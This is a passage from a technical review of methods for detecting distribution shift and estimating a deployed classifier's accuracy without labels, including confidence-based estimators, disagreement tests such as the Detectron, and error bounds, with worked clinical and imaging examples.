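Real users' language changes a great deal. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied the English prompts from a collection of one million prompts sent to OpenAI's models. They measured overlap with MAUVE, which groups embeddings into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs. A low MAUVE value means a large shift. MAUVE averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between prompts from different places, and it separated real shifts from random resamples better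 than the other measures they tried.

In comparisons judged by another language model, models fine-tuned on older or otherwise different prompts lost an average of 73% of the time to models fine-tuned on prompts like the new ones. This result shows how much a model could gain from retraining, but not whether its answers have become worse.

### Tables

Raw features can be sufficient for tabular data, because each column usually has its own meaning. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, applied MMD directly to batches of 50 malicious Android apps, using 470 raw features. Retraining only after an alarm gave about the same accuracy as retraining after every batch. However, they tuned their classifiers on the test cases, so the accuracies are higher than one could expect from a working system.

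Foundation models for tables also produce embeddings, and *TabMF* (2026) uses such a model to represent a whole dataset as a vector. Across nine prediction tasks, the distance between the old and new datasets' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the published drop in accuracy. This suggests that a good representation could indicate how much a shift harms accuracy, though nine tasks is a very small sample.

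A larger comparison is less encouraging. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, studied models that have trained on millions of synthetic tables and can make predictions for a new table from a set of labelled examples. They used 14 real shifts, half of them in ordinary tables and half in images or texts that a foundation model had converted into columns. A shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. They set every detector to raise an alarm on 5% of unshifted batches of 128 cases. Averaged over the datasets, three of the tests gave these results:

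| Test | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | 88% | 53% |
| Embeddings | 90% | 63% |
| MMD | 94% | 83% |

Tests that detected more of the harmful shifts also raised alarms more often on benign ones. All three tests raised an alarm every time on census records where the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. Those alarms were correct, because the tests check for any change in the data.

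### Two new scanners in pathology

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, compared embeddings and outputs on a real change of scanner. Their model, PathGen-CLIP, was trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and texts. It classifies a tissue image by comparing its embedding with those of two sentences, one describing a tumour and one describing normal tissue. The images came from the five hospitals in the Camelyon17 dataset. Three hospitals used the same type of scanner and supplied the 33,560 reference images. The fourth used a Hamamatsu scanner (34,904 images) and the fifth a Philips scanner (85,054 images). Half of the images from each source showed tumours, so prevalence did not differ between them.

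Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of the two new hospitals and measured how far their 512-dimensional embeddings lay from the reference sample. They divided each distance by its average for batches of reference images. The MMD and Wasserstein distances were about 25 times their reference averages at both hospitals. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each direction normally varies, was about 130 times its reference average at the fourth hospital and 270 times at the fifth. A domain classifier separated old images from new ones almost perfectly.

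The model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the fourth hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.06 at the fifth, where the Mahalanobis distance was twice as large.

The outputs did distinguish the two. Guan and Zhou computed a confidence index from the predicted tumour probabilities p:

index = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

A prediction of 80% contributes 0.6 to the average, and one of 47% contributes 0.06. The index was 0.05 to 0.06 lower than in the reference sample in every batch from the fourth hospital, and 0.09 to 0.12 higher in every batch from the fifth. A version that used entropy, another measure of uncertainty, gave the same pattern.

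This evidence is weaker than the 40 batches suggest. Batches from the same hospital share a scanner, staining and patients, so the study effectively compares one harmful shift with one benign shift. Guan and Zhou also introduced the index after plotting the predictions at these hospitals, and it has not yet been shown to work on data that played no part in its design.

### Choosing for a feared change

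A team that expects changes in disease frequency should test the model's predicted probabilities, class by class. Embeddings from a fixed self-supervised encoder are better for detecting new scanners, imaging protocols or patient groups. If the team is worried about a particular laboratory value, it should test that column directly, because an embedding would mix it with the other inputs.

If the team doesn't know what kind of shift to expect, it can test outputs and embeddings together. Roschewitz and colleagues found that this combination detected nearly every kind of shift they tried more than 80% of the time, in batches of 1,000 images. For a two-class model, adding the embedding test raises the number of tests in the Bonferroni correction from two to three, so the output tests need slightly more patients (about 9%) to detect a gap of the same size.

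Before relying on any representation, the team can simulate the change it is worried about, using labelled reference cases that were not used to fit the representation. For example, to simulate a new mix of scanners, it can draw batches of the size it plans to use in practice, with more images from one scanner, and count the alarms. It should also count the alarms on unchanged batches to estimate the false-alarm rate. With 200 draws, as in the experiments of Roschewitz and colleagues, the estimate of a 5% false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Because the cases are labelled, the team can also calculate whether the simulated change would lower the model's accuracy. This method doesn't work for a new diagnostic criterion, which leaves the inputs unchanged.

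## Does falling confidence give warning of lost accuracy?

The distance between old and new embeddings grew at both new pathology hospitals, but the model's average confidence fell only where its AUROC fell. This suggests monitoring confidence instead of embedding distance. Confidence is one of several scores a hospital can compute for each case, and these scores do not all measure the same thing.

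### Five scores for a single input

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score z_j for each class, called a logit. The softmax function, which is the earlier calibration formula with T = 1 and no offsets, turns the logits into the probabilities f_j(x). The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, which is what people usually mean by a model's confidence. Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

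H(x) = −Σ_j f_j(x) log f_j(x)

Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally probable. With only two classes, entropy and maximum probability rank cases by confidence in the same order.

Energy skips the softmax step:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10) both give a top probability of 94%. Their energies differ, at −4.1 and −14.1. Logits tend to be lower for inputs unlike the training data, so high energy is treated as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

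The Mahalanobis distance uses the embedding h of the input. It measures how far h lies from the mean μ_c of the nearest class, relative to the normal variation in each direction:

D²(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of embeddings within a class. Take the two independent laboratory values A and B, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A rise of 3 from the mean gives a distance of 3 if it occurs in B, but only 0.3 if it occurs in A. This score works best when each class forms a single elliptical cloud. The nearest-neighbour distance, from h to (say) the tenth-closest reference embedding, does not need that assumption.

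An analyst can turn any of these scores into a batch alarm by comparing averages, running a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the distribution, or counting extreme cases. Suppose the hospital sets a cutoff that 5% of reference cases exceed and calls any case beyond it unusual. A stable batch of 200 should then contain about ten unusual cases. An alarm set to go off at 16 or more gives a false alarm in 4.4% of batches when nothing has shifted. If the share of unusual cases doubles to 10%, the alarm goes off in 86% of batches. The cutoff has to come from reference cases that the model did not train on, because networks are more confident on their training cases and a cutoff set on those would cause alarms on stable data.

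### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An input is unfamiliar if p(x) is low. The model is probably wrong about it if p(y = ŷ | x) is low, where ŷ is the model's prediction. Neither condition implies the other. For example, an X-ray with a new type of pacemaker is unfamiliar but may show an obvious pneumonia. X-rays of the clinic's older patients are familiar, yet the model finds them hard to classify correctly. The two distances and energy are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. Maximum probability and entropy are closer to measures of likely error, but they can still miss errors. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) shows a network misclassifying images with high confidence because the ages, breeds or species in them were missing from its training data.

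In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested whether the distance between shifted images and the originals predicts how much accuracy ImageNet classifiers lose. They measured distance with MMD, the Fréchet distance (which compares means and covariances) and domain classifiers, and fitted a regression from each measure to the drop in accuracy on artificially corrupted images. The regressions also worked on other kinds of corruption, but not on natural shifts such as sketches or newly collected photographs. On natural shifts, the model's average confidence predicted accuracy better, without any regression.

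Energy can fail in the same way. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 batch scores by R², the share of the variation in accuracy across test sets that a straight-line fit to the score explains. For one network, on photographs with simulated fog, flash and camera motion, average energy explained 8% of the variation and the share of cases above a confidence threshold explained 99%. But for another network, on standard image corruptions, the same confidence measure explained only 41%.

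### Three estimates of accuracy

If a model is calibrated on the deployment data, its accuracy equals its average confidence. But most networks are overconfident even on validation data. Guillory and colleagues therefore introduced the difference of confidences (DoC), which estimates deployment accuracy by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the validation accuracy. Across the natural shifts they tested, a regression on DoC cut the error in predicting accuracy by 46%.

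Average thresholded confidence (ATC) comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It sets a threshold t on a score s(x), such as maximum probability or negative entropy, so that

share of validation cases with s(x) < t = error rate on validation cases

The estimated error rate in deployment is then the share of deployment cases below the same t.

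Suppose a model is 90% accurate on validation cases, and its average confidence is 95% on those cases and 91% in deployment. ATC sets the threshold so that 10% of validation cases fall below it, say at 70% confidence. In deployment, 18% of cases fall below that threshold.

| Estimator | Calculation | Estimated accuracy | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 91% | 91% | The model is calibrated on deployment data |
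| DoC | 90% − (95% − 91%) | 86% | Confidence exceeds accuracy by as much as before |
| ATC | 100% − 18% | 82% | The share of cases below t still equals the error rate |

Although average confidence has fallen, it is higher than the validated accuracy. The ATC estimate has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points in a batch of 200, not counting uncertainty in the threshold.

ATC's accuracy estimate is right as long as the number of correct predictions below the threshold equals the number of errors above it. Among 1,000 validation cases with 100 errors, for example, 60 errors and 40 correct predictions might lie below the threshold, with the other 40 errors above it. Now suppose that a deployment batch of 1,000 has 180 cases below the threshold, of which 110 are wrong and 70 are right. If 70 of the 820 predictions above the threshold are wrong, the accuracy is 82%, as estimated. If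 a new scanner artefact makes the model confidently wrong on 190 of those 820, the accuracy is 70%. None of the three estimates would change, because all of them use only the confidence values.

Such overconfidence is common. Earlier work cited in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) found that calibration degrades under shift even where a model keeps part of its accuracy. Recalibrating on validation data helps only if the correction still fits the new data. Garg and colleagues applied temperature scaling on validation data before running all three estimators. These are some of their mean absolute errors in percentage points, with negative entropy as the score for ATC:

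| Shift | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, natural shifts | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

The last three rows come from collections that group related kinds of objects into broad classes. A new subgroup might be a breed of dog that the model has never seen but should still call a dog. ATC had the smallest error in every row, but an error of 18 points is too large for most monitoring. New patient groups in a hospital are more like these new subgroups than like blurred photographs.

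Garg and colleagues also proved that no estimator can work for every shift. Accuracy can be determined from unlabelled data only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one possible p(y|x). In the example of the coughing patients, a model that always predicts "no pneumonia" is 95% accurate if the cause is an epidemic and 99.9% accurate if it is bad air, and data on the coughs alone cannot show which figure is right.

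### From accuracy to the confusion matrix

When a disease is rare, a model that clears everyone is right about most patients, so accuracy is not very informative. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) extends average confidence to the whole confusion matrix. It estimates precision, the share of flagged patients who are ill, as the average predicted probability of disease among those patients. It likewise estimates the share of cleared patients who are healthy as their average predicted probability of being healthy.

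Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, with an average probability of disease of 80%, and clears 800, with an average probability of health of 95%. CBPE then estimates:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Cleared | 40 | 760 |

The estimated sensitivity is 160/200 = 80%, and the estimated accuracy is 92%. If only 60% of the flagged patients are really ill, the actual accuracy is 88%. The accuracy estimate is four points too high, but the precision estimate is 20 points too high.

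*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) extends ATC and DoC in a similar way. CM-ATC sets separate thresholds for flagged and cleared patients, and CM-DoC measures the change in confidence separately for each group. The study compares these methods with CBPE and with simple versions of ATC and DoC that replace accuracy with the measure of interest.

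### A benchmark on chest X-rays

Flühmann and colleagues used three public collections of chest X-rays: CheXpertPlus (223,228 images), PadChest (160,861) and the NIH's ChestX-Ray8 (112,120). For each collection, they trained separate models to detect fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. The nine models had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94 on held-out images from their own collection. The researchers then estimated each model's performance on its own collection and on the other two, and compared the estimates with the true values. The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points (AUROC multiplied by 100), with the model's own collection before the slash and the other collections after it:

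| Measure | CBPE | ATC | CM-ATC | DoC | CM-DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.4 / 6.4 | 0.3 / 6.4 | 0.4 / 2.8 | 0.3 / 6.8 | 0.4 / 3.6 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2.9 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 6.9 | 2.1 / 5.4 | 1.2 / 7.3 | 1.3 / 10.2 |
| Sensitivity | 12.7 / 12.4 | 2.5 / 16.0 | 4.0 / 10.5 | 2.4 / 14.6 | 2.4 / 18.8 |
| Specificity | 9.3 / 10.3 | 0.3 / 7.3 | 0.2 / 3.1 | 0.3 / 7.5 | 0.3 / 3.5 |
| Precision | 47.1 / 47.6 | 0.8 / 23.6 | 0.9 / 14.8 | 0.8 / 19.2 | 0.8 / 15.5 |
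| F1 | 30.4 / 31.4 | 1.2 / 25.4 | 1.3 / 14.0 | 1.0 / 20.1 | 1.1 / 14.6 |
| AUROC | 2.4 / 7.9 | 0.5 / 5.2 | 0.5 / 7.4 | 0.4 / 6.4 | 0.6 / 12.2 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity.

CM-ATC did best overall on the other collections. Its accuracy estimates were off by less than three points, but its sensitivity estimates were off by more than ten, so a hospital could not use them to tell whether sensitivity had dropped by five points. CBPE's precision estimates were off by 47 points even without a shift, most likely because the models were badly calibrated. Class-specific temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but did not consistently improve the estimates.

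The study also simulated two shifts in the task of detecting pleural effusion. To create a covariate shift, the researchers added white bars to the sides of some images. In the training and validation data, 80% of images followed a pattern in which sick patients had bars and healthy ones did not, so the model learned to rely on the bars. The researchers then varied the share of images that followed the pattern from 0% to 100%, in test sets of 1,000 images. As the pattern became rarer, all the estimators detected the decline in the model's performance but underestimated its size. When the pattern became more common than in training, they underestimated the model's performance. The ATC methods gave the closest estimates.

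Prevalence shift caused worse failures. The share of sick patients was 38% in the original data, and the researchers varied it from 5% to 95%. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence. The simple versions of ATC and DoC estimated both well but failed to track the changes in precision and F1. The estimators based on the confusion matrix tracked those changes better, though still with large errors, and they wrongly estimated that sensitivity and specificity had changed.

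The errors in precision arise because CBPE relies on the model's probabilities, which a shift can make wrong. Suppose the pneumonia model from the epidemic example gives every flagged patient a probability of 53%. CBPE then estimates the precision at 53% both before and during the epidemic, although the true figure rises to 75%. Correcting the probabilities for the new class frequencies fixes the estimate, but after a change of scanner the same correction makes it worse. Flühmann and colleagues therefore recommend combining performance estimates with methods that detect and identify the type of shift.

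### Calibrating each class separately

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that calibrates confidence separately for each predicted class. Models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, and a single temperature cannot correct both errors. MOVAL also averages the results of three estimators, which may use entropy or energy instead of maximum probability.

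The evaluation covered 6,572 test settings, including skin lesions from seven outside collections and brain scans from 12 scanners that the model had not trained on. In classification, MOVAL's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. The error fell from 20.6 to 14.8 points for F1 and from 27.3 to 24.1 for precision. The F1 estimates were better for models that outline organs and lesions in three-dimensional scans, where the error fell from 16.1 to 7.7 points.

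MOVAL works best when only the equipment or imaging protocol has changed. Its developers advise users to rule out changes in the patient population or disease definition. If a shift may have changed how confidence relates to correctness, they recommend checking a small labelled sample.

### Looking at the mix of predictions

A model can be confident about every case and still be useless, for example if it puts all of them in the same class. Deng and colleagues therefore combine confidence with dispersion, the spread of predictions across classes. Their best measure is the nuclear norm. Let P be the matrix of predicted probabilities, with one row for each of n cases and one column for each of k classes. The normalised score is

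‖P‖_* / √(min(n, k) · n)

where ‖P‖_* is the sum of the singular values of P. With ten classes and at least ten cases, the score is 1 if every prediction is certain and the classes are equally common. It falls to 0.32 if every prediction is certain but names the same class, although average confidence is 100% in both situations. If the model gives every class a probability of 10% each time, the score is 0.1.

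Averaged over all the image benchmarks, the nuclear norm had an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for ATC and 0.86 for average confidence. R² shows only how closely a score follows accuracy, so an analyst still needs labelled examples of other shifts to turn the score into an accuracy estimate. The nuclear norm also became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one, which is normal in medicine. It still ranked 45 tumour classifiers well on slides from an unfamiliar hospital, where half of the images show tumours. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.19 for average confidence and 0.11 for ATC.

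*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that compares the mix of predictions with the class frequencies in the reference data. Suppose 20% of patients are ill, and a model suddenly flags 48% of all patients as ill with near certainty. An estimate based on average confidence would put the error rate near zero. But if 20% are still ill, at least 28% of all patients are healthy people whom the model has flagged. The method uses optimal transport to match the predicted probabilities to labels in the reference proportions with the smallest average mismatch, and takes that mismatch as the estimated error rate.

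Zang and colleagues tested this on 71 hourly recordings of sea radar. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and applied each to the other 70, where waves and weather differed. In the two-class task, the mean error was 32 points for average confidence, 31 for DoC, 27 for ATC, 3.8 for optimal transport, and 2.2 for a version of optimal transport with an ATC-style threshold. These averages give equal weight to each range of true error rates, so the detectors' worst failures count as much as their many easy cases.

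The method assumes that class frequencies stay the same, which is plausible for ships and buoys but not for epidemics. If the share of ill patients really rose to 48%, the method would estimate a 28% error rate for a perfect model.

### Logits and a second model

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) estimates accuracy from each case's position in logit space, because softmax discards some of the information in the logits. It fits anchor points in this space using validation cases, for which the analyst knows whether the model was right. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated probability that a prediction is correct, with less effect on more distant cases. The estimated accuracy is the average of these probabilities over a deployment batch.

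On Office-31, a collection of photographs of objects from three sources, the mean error was 7.8 points for ALSA, 38.7 for average confidence and 41.6 for ATC. But on a newer set of ImageNet test images, ALSA was off by 3.2 points and ATC by only 0.8. ALSA's anchors can be informed only about regions of the space that the validation cases cover, so it treats a prediction far from every anchor as a random guess among k classes, with a probability of 1/k of being right.

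A second model can provide separate evidence about the first model's accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a foundation model trained on captioned images. Its method, FRAP, adjusts CLIP's temperature so that CLIP's confidence matches the monitored model's, then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. It measures how well the monitored model's prediction fits this average and applies a threshold as ATC does. Estimates based on disagreement between models also compare one model's predictions with another's.

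Across 18 test collections, FRAP had a mean error of 6.5 points, compared with 12.3 for average confidence, 8.5 for ATC and 6.7 for a thresholded optimal-transport method. Replacing CLIP's predictions with random ones raised FRAP's error only to 8.1, slightly below ATC's, so most of FRAP's advantage over average confidence does not depend on CLIP's predictions being informative. On handwritten digits, FRAP's error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for DoC. The benchmarks included no medical scans, and a general model like CLIP may be less helpful there than on everyday photographs.

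## Does disagreement between models give warning of lost accuracy?

FRAP uses an outside model, CLIP, to check the monitored model. A hospital can also train its own diagnostic model a second time, from a different random start, and count how often the two versions disagree. Whenever they disagree, at least one is wrong, and counting the disagreements requires no confirmed diagnoses.

### When disagreement equals error

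If both versions err on 10% of patients, they can disagree on anywhere from 0% of patients, when their errors are identical, to 20%, when they err on different patients. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that real networks fall near the middle of this range. They trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. On new images from the same source, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

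Disagreement can match the error rate because of a kind of calibration. Training a model many times produces a collection of versions. The collection is calibrated if, among patients for whom 90% of the versions predict pneumonia, 90% have it. For these patients, a randomly chosen version is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, and two randomly chosen versions disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average for any training method and any data on which the collection is calibrated.

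A shift can break this equality. If a new scanner produces images on which 90% of versions still predict pneumonia but only 70% of the patients have it, the error rate rises to 34% while disagreement stays at 18%. In the worst case, the same artefact leads every version to predict pneumonia wrongly, and disagreement is zero. Versions trained on the same records are prone to such shared errors because they learn the same accidental patterns, such as the white bars that Flühmann and colleagues added to X-rays.

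Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches and tested each one on the other three. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error in all but three of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reproduced the work and found that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement increases. A hospital most needs the estimate when disagreement is high, but it can't check the calibration on new data without labels.

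### Agreement on a line

With many models, an analyst can do without this kind of calibration. Earlier research had found that for many shifts, the accuracies of different models before and after the shift lie close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(deployment accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Fitting the line this way requires labels from the new data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree usually follow nearly the same line, and computing those rates requires no labels.

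For photographs with simulated fog, the agreement rates gave a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. These values predict that a network with 90% accuracy on clear photographs will have 81% accuracy in fog, while the line fitted to true accuracies gives 80%. On datasets where the agreement rates formed a clear line, the estimates were off by 2 percentage points or less on average.

The method also gives some warning when it is likely to fail. On the tissue images of Camelyon17, a straight line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy across models and 23% of the variation in agreement. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an analyst can see the poor fit and distrust the accuracy estimate. Even on such datasets, Baek and colleagues found the method more accurate than competing methods.

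But the method needs a large collection of models, so a hospital with a single commercial model cannot use it. For most shifts, the experiments used at least 150 models. The two lines also match only for neural networks, not for random forests or logistic regression. Even with neural networks, a mistake that they all share can raise agreement and make the estimate too optimistic.

### Training models to disagree

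Two models trained in the usual way disagree only by accident. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, train new classifiers to disagree on purpose. If a classifier can match the deployed model on reference data while contradicting it on new patients, the reference data do not settle which of the two is right about those patients. Their test, the Detectron, measures how easily such contradictions arise:

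1. The analyst copies the deployed model f and continues training the copy on the labelled training data and the unlabelled batch together. The copy has to predict the training labels correctly and contradict f on the batch.
2. Training stops after a few rounds, or sooner if performance on held-out reference cases drops by more than 5%.
3. The analyst sets aside the batch cases on which the copy now contradicts f and trains another copy on the rest, up to a total of five.
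4. The test statistic φ is the share of the batch on which at least one copy contradicts f.
5. The analyst repeats the whole procedure on 100 random samples of unseen reference cases, each the size of the batch. The detector raises an alarm if φ for the batch exceeds the 95th percentile of these 100 values.

For the batch, the copies minimise a disagreement loss. If g_c(x) is the copy's probability for class c, and there are N classes, the loss for one case is

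ℓ_dis(x) = −[1/(N − 1)] Σ_{c ≠ f(x)} log g_c(x)

With two classes, this is the ordinary log loss with the label flipped. With more classes, it is lowest when the copy gives no probability to f's prediction and divides it equally among the other classes. The total loss is proportional to

Σ_training ℓ(x, y) + λ Σ_batch ℓ_dis(x), with λ = 1/(n + 1)

where ℓ is the ordinary log loss and n is the batch size. The small λ gives priority to the training data. If each correct training case earns one point and each contradiction earns λ, contradicting an entire batch of 20 earns only 20/21 of a point. A copy should therefore contradict f only where this costs it nothing on the training data.

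The comparison in step 5 is essential because a large network can memorise the batch. With enough training, the copies disagree with f on every case, whether or not the data have shifted. Suppose they disagree with f on 14 of 20 new patients after a few rounds. This justifies an alarm if they disagreed on no more than 10 of 20 in 95 of the reference runs, but not if 14 disagreements were also common in those runs.

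A second version of the test averages the probabilities that f and its copies predict for each case and computes the entropy of that average. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the entropies in the batch with those in the reference samples, which are again used to set the alarm threshold.

### Detection with ten to fifty cases

Ginsberg and colleagues tested the Detectron on three shifts, all of them harmful. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, their classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. From the first three Camelyon17 hospitals to the fifth, another classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 81%. The third shift was from heart patients in Cleveland and Hungary to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach, where the AUROC of a model made of decision trees fell from 0.88 to 0.70. The table gives the sensitivity for batches of 10, 20 and 50 cases, with a false-alarm rate of 5% on unshifted batches:

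| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs (BBSD) | 7 / 5 / 12% | 16 / 38 / 87% | 13 / 22 / 46% |
| Domain classifier | 3 / 4 / 4% | 11 / 59 / 59% | 15 / 51 / 98% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 24 / 10 / 5% | 42 / 62 / 69% | 9 / 12 / 27% |
| Entropy of an ordinary ensemble | 33 / 52 / 68% | 14 / 26 / 82% | 13 / 32 / 64% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83% | 97 / 100 / 96% | 24 / 57 / 82% |
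| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92% | 97 / 100 / 100% | 45 / 88 / 100% |

The advantage is greatest for the smallest batches, which suits hospitals that see few patients a week. On the heart data the comparison is not quite fair, because the Detectron and the domain classifier used decision trees while the other tests used a small neural network. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because estimating the threshold from 100 reference runs leaves a standard error of about two percentage points around the intended 5%.

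None of the three shifts was benign, so the table cannot show whether the Detectron ignores harmless changes. Guan and Zhou's pathology model improved at the fifth Camelyon17 hospital, so whether a change is harmful depends on the model. The Detectron accounts for this by building its copies from the model itself. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network trained on digits rotated by 0 to 80 degrees in steps of 20. It was almost equally accurate at every tested angle from −5 to 85 degrees. Copies that learn the same tolerance to rotation should have difficulty contradicting the network at angles between those used in training.

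This reasoning works only if the class of models is neither too rigid nor too flexible. If the deployed model is a straight-line classifier and the true boundary is curved, all the lines that fit the reference data may agree on new patients and still be wrong. If the model is extremely flexible, many versions of it fit the reference data but disagree just outside it, so even small, harmless shifts can raise an alarm.

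### An upper limit on the error rate

An alarm from the Detectron does not tell a hospital how much accuracy the model may have lost. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use deliberate disagreement to put an upper limit on the error rate. For any two classifiers f and h, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(f, h) = (share of deployment cases on which they disagree) − (share of reference cases on which they disagree)

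If y* is the rule that gives the true outcome for every input, the deployed model's error rate is its rate of disagreement with y*. By simple arithmetic,

deployment error = reference error + Δ(f, y*)

Nobody knows y* for the new data, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic h, a second classifier that agrees with f on reference cases and contradicts it on deployment cases as much as possible. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule. With n reference cases and m deployment cases, the following then holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

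deployment error ≤ reference error + Δ(f, h) + √[(1/(2m) + 2/n) ln(1/δ)]

where the first two terms on the right are measured on the samples. Suppose the reference error is 8%, and the critic contradicts f on 4% of reference cases and 19% of deployment cases. The discrepancy is 15 percentage points. With 10,000 reference cases, 1,000 deployment cases and δ = 1%, the last term adds 5.7 points, so the error rate is at most 28.7%. With only 100 deployment cases, the last term is 15.5 points, and the limit rises to 38.5%.

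The assumption is plausible because the critic is optimized to make f look inaccurate, while the true rule is not. But it is not guaranteed, because the critic is only a linear function of the network's features or logits. The bound also assumes that the same true rule applies to both periods, so it does not cover concept shift.

The assumption is likely to fail when the network is trained with domain-adversarial methods, which are designed to make it represent old and new data similarly. The critic then has little to distinguish them by, so its discrepancy stays small even if f makes many mistakes.

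Rosenfeld and Garg compared the bound with confidence-based estimates on 11 image benchmarks. For networks without domain-adversarial training, the results were:

| Method | Mean error of the estimate | Shifts where the true error rate did not exceed the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 points | 99% |
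| Critic on logits, without the last term | 8.3 points | 76% |

ATC's accuracy estimates were closer on average but too high for 70% of the shifts. The critic on logits gave estimates that were too high for about 1% of the shifts, rising to 25% with domain-adversarial training.

Because the limit is designed to be safe, it may be far above the real error rate. Suppose a critic in the clinic can use only the patients' ages. After the retirement home opens, the critic with the largest discrepancy disagrees with the model on every older patient, and the discrepancy is 50% − 30% = 20 points. Without its last term, the limit is 28%, while the real error rate is 10%. After the university opens, a critic that disagrees with the model on every younger patient also has a discrepancy of 20 points. The limit is again 28%, although the error rate has fallen to 6%.

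### Discounting the overlap

Part of the looseness comes from cases that could belong to either period. For these, training pushes the critic both to agree and to disagree with f on nearly identical inputs. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) shows that the critic then disagrees more than it needs to. Its method, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, trains a domain classifier and multiplies each deployment case's disagreement loss by the classifier's probability that the case is new. A scan that could easily have come from the old period therefore gets little weight, and the critic disagrees mainly on scans that are clearly new.

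For networks without domain-adversarial training, this reduced the mean error of the logit-based estimate from 15.3 to 11.9 points on the same image benchmarks plus a collection of online comments. The limit held for 93% of shifts, compared with 99% for the original method. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap.

The proof also assumes that, within the overlap, f makes no more errors on the new data than on the old. The retirement home example violates this assumption. Every kind of patient in the new batch also occurs in the reference sample, so the overlap is complete, but f makes errors more often because difficult patients are more common. The limit may still hold in such a case, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

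### Sampling alternatives instead of training them

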